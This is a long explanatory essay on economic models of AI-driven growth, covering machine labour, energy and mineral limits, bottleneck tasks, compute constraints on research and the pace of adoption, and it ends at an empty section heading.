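Hanson adds human workers and falling computer prices to this picture. In his model, ordinary computers complement people, while intelligent machines can take their jobs. He assumes that general technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5%, and the price of computers halves every two years.

At first, an intelligent machine costs more than its work is worth, so nobody builds one. It becomes a good investment once its yearly earnings cover the interest on its price and the loss in its resale value. At 10% interest, a $100,000 machine would have to earn about $45,000 a year, mostly because its price falls quickly. Until machines reach that point, human wages rise with output per person, at about 2.8% a year. Afterwards, competition ties wages to the machine's earnings, which halve every two years. After ten years of this decline,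 a wage that began at $45,000 would be about $1,400.

Hanson's formula for the growth rate is:

$$g = \frac{1\% + 1.5\%\,h + 34.7\%\,m}{1 - 0.5 - m}$$

Here computer prices fall by 34.7% a year, with continuous compounding. In the production function, h is the exponent on human labour, m is the exponent on machines, and the 0.5 is the exponent on other capital. Before intelligent machines, h is 0.25 and m is 0.02, so output grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Once machines can do all human work, h falls to zero and m rises to 0.27, so output grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months.

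Most of that jump depends on computers continuing to get cheaper, as other values in the formula show:

| Time for computer prices to halve | Growth before machine labour | Growth with machine labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years (Hanson's value) | 4.3% | 45% |
| 4 years | 3.6% | 25% |
| 10 years | 3.2% | 12% |
| Prices never fall | 2.9% | 4.3% |

Making more copies of machines isn't enough for rapid growth in Hanson's model, because he deliberately assumes diminishing returns. The exponents on the inputs add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only 71%. Increasing all the exponents by a fifth would bring the doubling time below six months.

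In the 45% case, the machine population doubles about every ten months, while output takes 18 months to double. Output per worker, human or machine, therefore keeps falling, as it does in Malthus's theory when population grows faster than the food supply.

Some customers may insist on human service, perhaps for status. If such jobs keep an exponent of just 0.05 in the production function, output doubles every 27 months instead of 18, and wages rise by about 30% a year instead of collapsing.

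Hanson also models machines taking over jobs one at a time, starting with those in which people have the smallest advantage. The human wage then equals a machine's earnings multiplied by the human advantage in the next job to be automated. If machine earnings halve every two years, that advantage must double every two years to keep wages steady. Wages could rise forever if the advantage had no upper limit in the last jobs, but otherwise they would eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices.

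Machines could go from doing 25% of jobs to 75% in about four years. Suppose the human advantage is three times as large in the job three quarters of the way along the list as in the job a quarter of the way along. Output per person must then rise ninefold relative to the cost of using a computer for this shift to happen. Over four years, falling computer prices provide a factor of 4, and output growth of 22% a year provides the remaining 2.25.

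In one variation of Hanson's model, technology and computer prices improve with production experience instead of at fixed rates. Lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 then cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. A result this sensitive is a poor basis for a forecast, and Hanson uses fixed rates for his main estimates.

He also assumes that new machines are ready immediately and never wear out, and he leaves out new kinds of jobs. To support such fast growth, he cites his own projection from historical trends, which estimated that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025 (the median date). World output still grows by about 3% a year.

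### Machines that improve while they multiply

The economist William Nordhaus described a "supply-side singularity" in 2021. According to *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), he assumes that the productivity of capital rises exponentially for reasons outside the model, and that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1.

In the simple machine equation, this would mean that a grows over time. If a starts at 0.5 and rises by 3% a year, the growth rate of machines increases from 7.5% to 20% in about 23 years and keeps rising. Growth is then faster than exponential, but despite the name, there is no mathematical singularity, because the number of machines never becomes infinite in a finite time.

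One test of whether an economy is on this path is capital's share of income, which should rise towards 100% if capital can replace labour easily enough. Suppose effective capital grows 10% a year faster than labour. Capital's share would then take about 145 years to rise from one third to 90% if the elasticity of substitution is 1.25, and about 58 years if it is 2.

The evidence so far is weak. In the RAND report *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) notes that much of the measured rise in capital's share comes from housing, and that the share excluding housing has been fairly flat. According to Sytsma, Nordhaus concluded that no such shift was imminent under his main assumptions, though it remained possible in the long run.

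Farboodi and colleagues explain within their model why machines improve. Doing a task produces data about it, and the data make machines better at that task. For example, a delivery firm that records its drivers' routes is collecting data to train a driverless van. In one of their simulations, 1% more data makes a machine 0.2% more productive.

If the stock of machines is fixed, automation becomes extremely slow. With that 0.2% figure, each halving of the share of tasks that people do takes 15 times as long as all the time before it. If people did 10% of tasks in year 10, they would still do 5% in year 160. Machines could do those tasks, but each machine is worth more doing other tasks.

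If output can buy more machines, the two processes reinforce each other. More machines produce more data, and more data make every machine more productive. If output per machine rises by ω percent when total output rises by 1%, then, ignoring wear:

$$\frac{dY}{dt} \ge sY^{1+\omega}$$

The power is above 1, so growth is hyperbolic however small ω is. Farboodi and colleagues prove that output becomes infinite in finite time, even if data bring steeply diminishing returns and machines wear out quickly. But if growth starts at 5% a year, this inequality allows the singularity to come as late as year 100 when ω is 0.2, or year 40 when ω is 0.5. The proof also assumes that nothing physical limits the number of machines.

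Wages level off in this model instead of falling as they do in Hanson's, where the cost of using a machine keeps dropping and lowers the pay of anyone who competes with machines. Here machines become more productive, but the return their owners demand rises at the same rate, so a given amount of machine work never becomes much cheaper.

### Tool economies and agent economies

Sytsma estimates how much difference machine labour could make by 2045. In his Tool World, AI only helps human researchers. In his Agent World, AI also works and does research on its own, so total labour becomes:

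$$L = L_{\text{human}} + \omega \chi C$$

C is the stock of computing hardware, χ is the number of AI agents that each unit of hardware can run, and ω is now the number of human workers that one agent can replace. Sytsma runs 1,000 simulations with different values, in which one agent replaces 1 to 10 workers and society spends 0.3% to 10% of output on hardware. The price of hardware falls by 15% a year until it reaches 1% of its 2025 level.

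| | Average yearly growth | Median yearly growth | Average output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, the agent economy is 3.55 times as large as the tool economy by 2045, but a minority of runs with explosive growth raise that average. Two economies growing at the median rates in the table would differ by a factor of only 1.65 after 20 years. In about 2% of runs, the agent economy ends up slightly smaller because its agents are few and inefficient.

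The number of agents per unit of hardware explains more of the variation than any other quantity, followed by the share of output spent on hardware. Sytsma has so little evidence about χ that his highest value is 1,000 times his lowest. The simulations can't isolate the effect of copying workers, because agents also do research, and growth is fastest where they make up at least 90% of researchers. Sytsma assumes safe agents and a smooth transition, so he intends Agent World as an upper bound. The comparison still shows that machine labour doesn't necessarily bring growth of 30% or 45% a year, even when machines are perfect substitutes for people.

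### How fast a factory could copy itself

Living things show that complicated machines can copy themselves very quickly. Writers on the "industrial explosion", in which machines that build more machines rapidly expand production, use the example of living things to argue that factories could grow much faster than they do now. 80,000 Hours points out that fruit flies can copy a brain and a miniature "robot" body in about a week.

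| What grows | Approximate doubling time | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria in rich broth | 20 minutes | Ready-made nutrients |
| Duckweed, a tiny floating plant | 2 days | Light, air, water and dissolved minerals |
| Fruit flies | A week or less | Yeast and rotting fruit |
| An economy growing 30% a year | 2.6 years | Raw materials and energy |
| The present world economy | 23 years | Raw materials, energy and human labour |

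The comparison shows that the laws of physics don't require a complex object to take years to reproduce, and that fast copying doesn't depend on rare materials or extreme temperatures. But it has several weaknesses as a forecast for factories.

Flies and laboratory bacteria start with food that other organisms have already made. A robot factory supplied with finished chips and motors might also copy its robots quickly, but that would leave out the slow work of making those parts. Duckweed is a fairer comparison because it builds itself from simple ingredients, but a duckweed plant fits on a fingertip and contains everything it needs to reproduce. Nobody knows how small a complete set of mines, solar panels, chip factories and robots could be. Large organisms also tend to reproduce slowly, so elephants are probably a better guide than bacteria to how quickly a steelworks could be copied.

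Maximum growth rates don't last in nature, either. If a bacterium and its descendants kept dividing every 20 minutes, they would together weigh as much as the Earth in less than two days, but they run out of food first.

The time needed to build a factory also limits growth, separately from how much the factory produces. Suppose people reinvest everything, machines never wear out, and each new machine takes T years to build. The machines finished today were paid for out of the output of T years ago, when the stock was smaller. The growth rate g therefore satisfies:

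$$g = a e^{-gT}$$

If machines produce their own value every six months, a is 2. With no construction delay, the stock doubles every four months. With a three-year delay, growth falls to 48% a year, and the stock takes about 17 months to double. Doubling the machines' productivity would then raise growth only to 62%. 80,000 Hours similarly says that the time it takes to build an entire production loop, from solar panels and chip factories to robots, limits how fast growth can be.

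Better technology might shorten the loop. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI research could bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade, probably followed by explosive industrial growth. But they expect slower gains in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. New mining and manufacturing methods often need such experiments, so AI research would probably shorten the time it takes to design a factory sooner than the time it takes to build one.

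### Sunlight as a carrying capacity

Any exponential industrial expansion on Earth would eventually run short of energy. The logistic equation can describe this limit, with energy use as A and the available supply as the carrying capacity K.

People now use a little over 600 exajoules of energy a year, an average of about 20 terawatts. Sunlight arrives at about 1,361 watts per square metre, and the Earth intercepts it over a disc of about 127.5 million square kilometres, so it receives about 174,000 terawatts. It reflects roughly 30% and absorbs about 120,000 terawatts. Energy use would have to grow about 6,000-fold, or double between 12 and 13 times, to match the amount absorbed.

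| Growth rate at the start | Exponential growth reaches the ceiling | Logistic growth reaches 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year | 13 years | 16 years |
| 30% a year | 33 years | 42 years |
| 3% a year | 294 years | 369 years |

Even a supply this large can sustain rapid growth for only a few decades. Errors in estimating the limit matter little, because a limit twice as high allows only one more doubling.

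The practical limit is much lower. Solar panels covering a tenth of all land and turning 20% of the sunlight into electricity would supply about 550 terawatts. Current energy use could double fewer than five times before reaching that limit, which would take about five years at one doubling a year, or a little over a century at 3% annual growth. Collecting energy in space would raise the limit, but building the equipment there would take time too.

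Forethought estimates, in a figure cited by 80,000 Hours, that 5% of solar energy could power 100 trillion robots if they were about as efficient as human bodies. The arithmetic is roughly right, since 5% of the sunlight Earth absorbs is 6,000 terawatts, enough for 60 trillion robots that use 100 watts each. The assumed efficiency is harder to achieve, because a single leading AI chip can use about 1,000 watts and a robot's motors would need additional power.

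### Heat, minerals and growth in value

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Solar panels mostly capture sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, although dark panels on pale sand absorb more. Nuclear power adds new heat. If it supplied 1,200 terawatts, 60 times today's total energy use, it would add 1% to the heat that the Earth absorbs from the Sun. That would warm the planet by about 0.6°C before counting feedbacks such as extra water vapour. Ten times as much would warm it by about 6°C. Waste heat would therefore be fairly tolerable after six doublings of energy use, but dangerous after nine or ten.

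Minerals could limit growth sooner. A hundred trillion robots weighing 60 kilograms each would weigh 6 trillion tonnes in total, more than all the steel that would be made in 3,000 years at the current rate. The Earth's crust contains plenty of iron, so the supply would depend on how fast mines and steelworks could expand. Copper is scarcer. If each robot contained one kilogram, they would need 100 billion tonnes, about 50 times the roughly 2 billion tonnes that geologists have identified.

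Forethought expects energy to limit robots before raw materials do. That seems plausible only if manufacturers can replace scarce metals with common ones, as aluminium can often replace copper. Economists measure how easily one material can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. Recycling helps a stable population of machines much more than a growing one. When the stock doubles every year, machines built ten years ago can supply at most about a thousandth of the metal needed to replace all of today's stock.

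Economic output is measured in value, so it can keep growing after energy and material use stop growing. A better medicine, for example, may need no more material than the old one. Output growth is approximately growth in energy use plus growth in value per unit of energy. If an economy growing by 30% a year reached its energy ceiling while value per unit of energy rose by 2% a year, its growth would slow to 2%.

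Computing has a lot of room for such gains. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature requires at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, known as Landauer's limit, and present chips use thousands of times more. Physical work has much less room, because no design can reduce the minimum energy needed to lift a brick. An economy could therefore become far richer in calculation and design without becoming equally rich in houses.

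### Chips, memory and electricity

The supply of chips and electricity limits AI long before sunlight does. 80,000 Hours reports that AI chip production doubles roughly every year. The computing power of leading AI companies grows about three- to fourfold a year, and their revenue four- to fivefold. The loop from chips to revenue is already strong by those figures, although better software accounts for part of the revenue growth.

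Electricity may become a harder constraint. Sytsma cites an estimate that AI data centres could need 327 gigawatts by 2030, nearly a tenth of the world's current average electricity generation. If demand then doubled every year, it would equal all of today's generation in about three and a half years. More efficient chips would let computing power grow faster than electricity use, but data centres would still need power stations and cables. Sytsma's simulations leave out this constraint, which would most affect the runs with the most agents.

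*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) treats computing capacity as limited by whichever of power, memory and data connections can support the least work. Suppose a data centre has enough power for 100 units of work a second, memory fast enough for 60 and connections fast enough for 80. It can do only 60, and doubling the power supply wouldn't help. A shortage of memory can therefore leave expensive processors idle even when electricity is plentiful.

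Cooling also uses some of the power. If a cooling system removes four units of heat for each unit of electricity it uses, at most 80% of the power reaching the equipment can go to computing. Losses in transformers and chips reduce the useful share further.

### What a power limit can rule out

Jafari and colleagues use these constraints to derive an upper bound on AI progress:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \le \Phi(I)\,\phi$$

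I is capability, and φ is the fastest pace of improvement that power, memory and data connections allow. The function Φ(I) measures how much faster a more capable AI can improve with the same resources. If φ stays finite and Φ grows no faster than in proportion to I, a singularity cannot occur. The proof uses the same integral as Ord's test for smooth growth.

Suppose capability starts at 1 and φ is 0.5 a year. If Φ(I) = I, capability can rise at most 148-fold in ten years, so even a strict power limit permits very fast exponential growth. If Φ(I) = I², the same limit permits a singularity after two years. A limit on power therefore rules out a singularity only if the software feedback is weak enough, and the limit itself is not evidence that it is.

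The bound also depends on the greatest possible gain in capability for each bit of information a computer erases. Physics limits how many bits a computer can erase with a given amount of energy, but not how much an algorithm can learn per bit erased. Without a measured value for that gain, we can't use the formula to calculate how fast AI could improve in a particular data centre.

Finance adds another limit. Jafari and colleagues assume that lenders charge interest and lend only up to a fixed multiple of a company's capital. They also assume that chips and electricity become more expensive as orders increase. Under these assumptions, capital can grow at most exponentially, and 1% more capital buys at most 1% more computing power in the long run.

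Shortages can slow growth that would otherwise accelerate. Suppose a 1% rise in an AI's capability speeds up yearly progress by 0.8% through better software, and 1% more computing power speeds it up by 0.4%. If a company's capital grows in proportion to its AI's capability, and 1% more capital buys 1% more computing power, then a 1% rise in capability speeds up progress by 1.2% in total. Growth accelerates because this is more than 1%. If shortages mean that 1% more capital buys only 0.4% more computing power, the total falls to 0.96%, and growth slows. But if better software alone contributed 1.1%, growth would accelerate even with a shortage of new chips.

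## Tasks that cannot be sped up

Money can eventually relieve a shortage of chips, but some work is hard to speed up at any price. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, even if a computer designed the drug in an afternoon. If enough of the economy depends on such work, machines could take over most tasks while the economy keeps growing at its usual rate.

### A fast task and a slow one

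Suppose a drug industry has two tasks, designing drugs and testing them. Let x₁ be the amount of design work and x₂ the amount of testing, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. Output is then:

$$Y = \frac{2}{\frac{1}{x_1} + \frac{1}{x_2}}$$

Output is 1 with one unit each of design work and testing. The table shows output when AI multiplies the design work but testing stays the same, with two higher elasticities for comparison.

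| Increase in design work | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000-fold | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | no limit | no limit |

At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the first tenfold increase in design work raises output by 82% and the next by only 9%. After that, doubling the design work would add almost nothing, but doubling the testing would almost double output.

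The table leaves out that designers can retrain as testers. Suppose one worker does each task, and AI then makes design work ten times as productive. If both workers spend about three quarters of their time on testing, output reaches 2.31 instead of 1.82. The ceiling also rises from 2 to 4, because both could test full-time if design took no time.

Suppose machines do a share m of all tasks in unlimited amounts, and people divide themselves among the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output is at most 1/(1 − m)² times what people could produce alone. That is 4 times if machines do half the tasks and 10,000 times if they do 99%. After that, growth continues only if machines keep taking over tasks or people become more productive at the remaining ones.

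### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described this problem in 1967. Farming and manufacturing had become much more productive, but their share of the economy had shrunk as slowly improving services took up more of it. A string quartet still needs four players, and their pay has to keep up with what they could earn elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. Economists call this cost disease. In the drug industry with an elasticity of 0.5, design and testing each start with half of all spending, but after design work increases a hundredfold, testing takes 99%.

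*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) combines cost disease with automation. It starts from an older model with an elasticity of 1, in which long-run growth per person equals the growth rate of technology divided by the share of tasks that people still do. If technology improves by 1% a year, growth is 2% when machines do half the tasks and 10% when they do 90%. Under this model, growth should have sped up throughout the industrial age as machines took over more tasks, but in the United States it stayed roughly steady in the twentieth century.

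With an elasticity below 1, growth can stay steady while machines take over. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines eventually do nearly every task, yet output grows by about 2% a year and workers still earn about two thirds of all income. At an elasticity of 0.5, this growth rate requires machines to take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, so after 300 years they would do 95% of the tasks people did at the start. If automation is too fast relative to investment, this balance can fail and nearly all income then goes to the owners of capital.

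Automating research works in a similar way. If ideas get harder to find, a single wave of automation speeds up research for a while without changing the long-run growth rate, but steady automation raises that rate. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining research tasks each year has the same effect as increasing the number of researchers by 2% a year.

### Four ways growth could still explode

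Aghion and colleagues also describe four cases in which growth explodes despite these forces.

- Machines do every task in producing goods, and technology keeps improving. The growth rate then rises without limit, but there is no singularity.
- Machines do every research task. If β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, is below 1, output becomes infinite in finite time.
- Machines do only some of the tasks, but the elasticity of substitution is 1. If they do half the work in both production and research, and β is 0.5, a singularity follows when 1% better technology directly raises output by more than 0.5%.
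- AI improves its own intelligence without limit. Output follows if this intelligence also keeps speeding up innovation in physical work.

The result in the third case depends heavily on the elasticity, because at 0.5 growth in the same half-automated economy would not explode. Aghion and colleagues have a good reason to assume a value below 1 in research. If it were above 1, investment in ordinary equipment would make growth explode under fairly general conditions, even without further automation, and this hasn't happened.

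They also raise objections to the cases with full automation. AI may be better at finding ideas, but it can't change which ideas there are to find, so ideas could still run short. Some physical processes may also be hard to improve. The laws of thermodynamics, for example, limit the efficiency of power stations. Economic growth has not accelerated since the Second World War, even though computers have become about 100 billion times faster.

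Innovation could also slow down if research still needs people for its final steps, because companies earn very little from paying people to finish an invention when the next one replaces it almost immediately.

### Weak links in the economy

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls tasks that limit everything else "weak links". People have 100 million times more transistors on their desktops than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide what to calculate. Jones thinks AI could well raise US growth above the roughly 2% a year of the past 150 years, but expects large gains only once machines can do the vast majority of the weak-link tasks.

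Software makes up about 2% of US output. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, an unlimited supply of software would make the country only about 2% richer. This estimate covers only what people use software for now, not the work it could take over from other parts of the economy, such as accounting.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that within a given task, the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. At that rate, machines that start out only as productive as people at a task are at least 2.4 times as productive after 30 years. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, attributes about half of past growth to automation.

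Jones's simulations of future growth vary widely. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites results in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. The 4% amounts to about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year over 14 years. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) reports that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere". The blogger expects at least 30%, because they think automation will happen earlier than Jones assumes.

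So weak links alone don't imply slow growth. The forecast also depends on how quickly machines take over those links, which we can't determine from past data. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) bases the cautious forecast in its title on Jones's essay. Even if growth is slow, AI could do serious harm early. Jones warns that damage to one link can cause large losses, so someone could use AI to attack the financial system before AI has made the economy much richer.

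In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review the debate about whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster. They give three main reasons to expect it: AI workers would restore the link between output and the size of the workforce, their numbers could rise quickly, and rapid automation could bring a large jump in output. They also consider nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and find most of them unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can replace human labour broadly, but that high confidence is unwarranted.

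### The scarcest nutrient

Farming has a version of the same problem. In the 1840s, the German chemist Justus von Liebig popularised the rule that the nutrient in shortest supply relative to a plant's needs limits the plant's growth. If a field has enough nitrogen for eight tonnes of wheat but enough phosphorus for only five, it yields five tonnes, and extra nitrogen makes no difference. In economic terms, the elasticity of substitution between the nutrients is zero.

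Real plants are more flexible. They can grow more roots to find a scarce nutrient. In many field experiments, adding nitrogen or phosphorus alone helps growth a little, but adding both helps much more. Economies can adapt even more than plants, because a shortage raises prices, which rewards people for finding a substitute. In the early twentieth century, the chemists Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch developed a way to make fertiliser from nitrogen in the air. But finding a substitute can take decades, and another nutrient may then become the limit.

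### Chips for experiments

In AI research, the limiting input may be computing power for experiments. If its elasticity of substitution with labour is below 1 and the supply of chips is fixed, research effort has a ceiling even with unlimited artificial researchers. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas got easier to find, in which case human researchers alone could eventually cause an intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider that fairly implausible, so they tried to measure the elasticity.

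The study uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company can easily replace researchers with chips, it should buy many more chips per researcher when wages rise relative to the price of computing. In the baseline version, a 1% rise in relative wages goes with 2.58% more computing power per researcher. This elasticity means that labour and computing power are good substitutes, so a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion.

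Their other version counts experiments at the scale of the company's newest models instead of raw computing power. This gives an estimated elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The answers differ because models grew so fast. If the price of computing halves while the newest model needs ten times as much of it, a full-sized experiment costs five times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing as it got cheaper, which looks as if they chose to replace people with chips. But full-sized experiments became more expensive even relative to wages, so the same spending also suggests that researchers can't do without these experiments.

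Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-sized experiments the same for every company in every year, which probably biases the second estimate towards zero. The baseline estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89 if computing prices are calculated another way, and 0.89 is too close to 1 to tell whether labour and computing power are substitutes.

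### How much happens before the bottleneck

An elasticity slightly below 1 still allows a large burst of progress. Suppose computing power accounts for two thirds of research spending and labour for the rest. With computing power fixed, unlimited labour would not raise research effort at all at an elasticity of zero, but would raise it 1.5-fold at 0.5, about 5-fold at 0.8 and about 30-fold at 0.89.

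The number of tasks that only people can do may also shrink quickly. Tadepalli estimates from METR's time horizons that each time the length of task AI can complete doubles, AI automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. On this estimate, the return on capability is 3.45 and the return on efficiency is 1.07, both above the threshold of 1. When Tadepalli varies the inputs to reflect uncertainty, both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulations, though he warns against reading that as a probability.

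These estimates assume that the tasks that take people longest are the hardest to automate. A researcher may need only a few minutes to choose which idea to test, yet this could be among the last tasks AI learns to do well. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which sufficiently fast automation overcomes such bottlenecks, but note that there is no data on which tasks will remain difficult.

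### Small experiments and large models

Researchers can also use fewer chips by testing ideas on small models. If results from a model a thousandth of the usual size carry over to a full-sized one, the computing power for one full-sized experiment is enough for 1,000 small ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small models, but that such tests may be a poor guide to what works at the largest scales.

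According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed improvements from small models and measured how much more computing power the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient. When other studies' estimates for better data and other changes are added, the total at small scale is still less than 100-fold.

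Most of the remaining progress seems to come from two changes that matter more as models grow. The first is the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Extrapolated to the computing power of 2023, its advantage is 352-fold. The second change, a better balance between model size and training data, multiplies the gain by another 3.7. Together they account for 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain in this reconstruction, measured on a logarithmic scale.

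A company with a fixed stock of chips would have seen very uneven progress. With 2023's computing power in 2017, it would have got the whole 352-fold gain from the transformer at once. All the other improvements between 2012 and 2023 would have added less than a tenfold gain. Most companies kept buying chips, so they got the transformer's benefit gradually. This looked like steady algorithmic progress and may have inflated estimates of r.

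The 352-fold figure is an extrapolation from models with at most 29 million adjustable numbers, tiny by current standards. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and everything after 2023. But it gives some support for relying on small experiments, since the transformer was already clearly better in small models and its lead grew with size. Extrapolating the trend to the computing power of 2017 gives a 77-fold advantage, close to an earlier estimate of 60-fold. Gundlach and colleagues think there may also be ideas that hurt small models but help large ones. Researchers who tested only small models would probably discard such ideas.

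## How fast firms, workers and institutions adjust

Research bottlenecks delay better AI, and even once it exists, firms, workers and institutions usually have to change before they gain much from it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that people may keep doing research that machines could do equally well at the same cost, because of regulation or because the technology spreads slowly through the economy. AI could therefore improve every few months while output barely changes.

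### From steam engines to electric motors

Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet in 1900 only 3% of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which offered electrification as a precedent when many economists were puzzled that computers had done so little for measured productivity.

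In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine drove all the machines through belts running at the same speed. Builders stacked these factories on several floors around the engine, according to History News Network. Replacing the engine with one big electric motor brought little benefit. Owners made large gains when they redesigned the whole factory, giving each machine its own motor and arranging the machines to suit the work. The shift to this design took about fifty years from the invention of the motor, according to *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI*.

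*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) traces a surge in American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to the new electrified factories, which saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour. Krugman gives equal weight to two other precedents, the boom after the Second World War, which didn't depend on radical new technologies, and the computer boom of the 1990s and 2000s, which ended disappointingly early.

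### The productivity J-curve

A new technology needs complementary investments, such as training and new ways of organising work. Firms spend money and staff time on these immediately, but the investments mostly don't count as output, so measured productivity dips before it rises. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

Suppose a firm produces output worth 100 a year. For three years, a tenth of its staff redesign the work around AI, and output falls to 90. Output then rises to 125. Statisticians record a 10% fall followed by a 39% jump, though output ends up 25% above its original level. The firm loses 30 in total over the three years and needs another 1.2 years to make it up.

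Faster AI progress can make this investment in redesign less attractive. If a new generation of AI makes the redesign obsolete a year after the firm finishes it, the firm would have done better to wait. But newer AI may need much less redesign.

The J-curve is hard to test early on, because it predicts the same disappointing figures as the theory that AI isn't very useful. It would be better evidence if a firm's gains kept growing as its staff learned to use the tools.

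### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect large effects. In their newsletter of the same name, they divide the process into four stages, each with its own limits on speed. Developers create a capability, then turn it into a useful product. Users then learn to work with it, and finally organisations and laws change.

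This is why Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improving AI would transform the economy quickly. Suppose the four stages take two, one, three and ten years. Making the first stage ten times as fast shortens the total from 16 years to 14.2. Many of the remaining obstacles lie outside the technology, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

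They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but the effect depends on how much they use it and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. GPT-5, which switched between models automatically, then raised that share dramatically. This suggests that a better product can sometimes remove an obstacle that seemed to come from people's slowness to change their habits.

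### Workers who need no new factory

AI may need less reorganisation than electric motors did. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that AI resembles people closely enough to fit into existing work, much as a lawyer can consult a paralegal without redesigning the firm. Doctors can ask a chatbot for advice without waiting for their hospital to buy a system. The essay cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The gap between those figures shows how much adoption rates depend on which uses a survey counts.

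The essay also argues that the most aggressive adopters, rather than the average firm, set the pace. It focuses mainly on AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories have skilled users and face few regulations, so AI research could accelerate while most hospitals and factories continue as before. This is a good answer to the claim that slow diffusion would prevent an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't show that the wider economy would change quickly.

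In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) calls slow diffusion an excuse for what AI still can't do. Patel argues that skilled immigrants start working in a new economy almost immediately, and that a truly human-level AI should fit into a company even more easily. It could read all of the company's messages and files in minutes, and an employer could copy one that had already proved itself. Patel infers that firms buy so little AI labour because current models can't learn on the job as people do.

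As evidence, Patel says that AI companies' revenue is four orders of magnitude below what human-level AI would earn, given that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. That gap has since narrowed. In August 2026, Reuters and The Business Times reported annualised revenue of over $65 billion at Anthropic and over $40 billion at OpenAI. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, their wages are a few hundred times the two companies' combined revenue. By Patel's test, AI is becoming much more useful but is still far from replacing knowledge workers in general.

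New firms could shorten the delay because they have no old routines to replace, just as the owner of a new factory could plan for electric motors from the start. But they still face the rules and customers of their industry; a new hospital designed around AI, for example, needs the same licences as an old one.

### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

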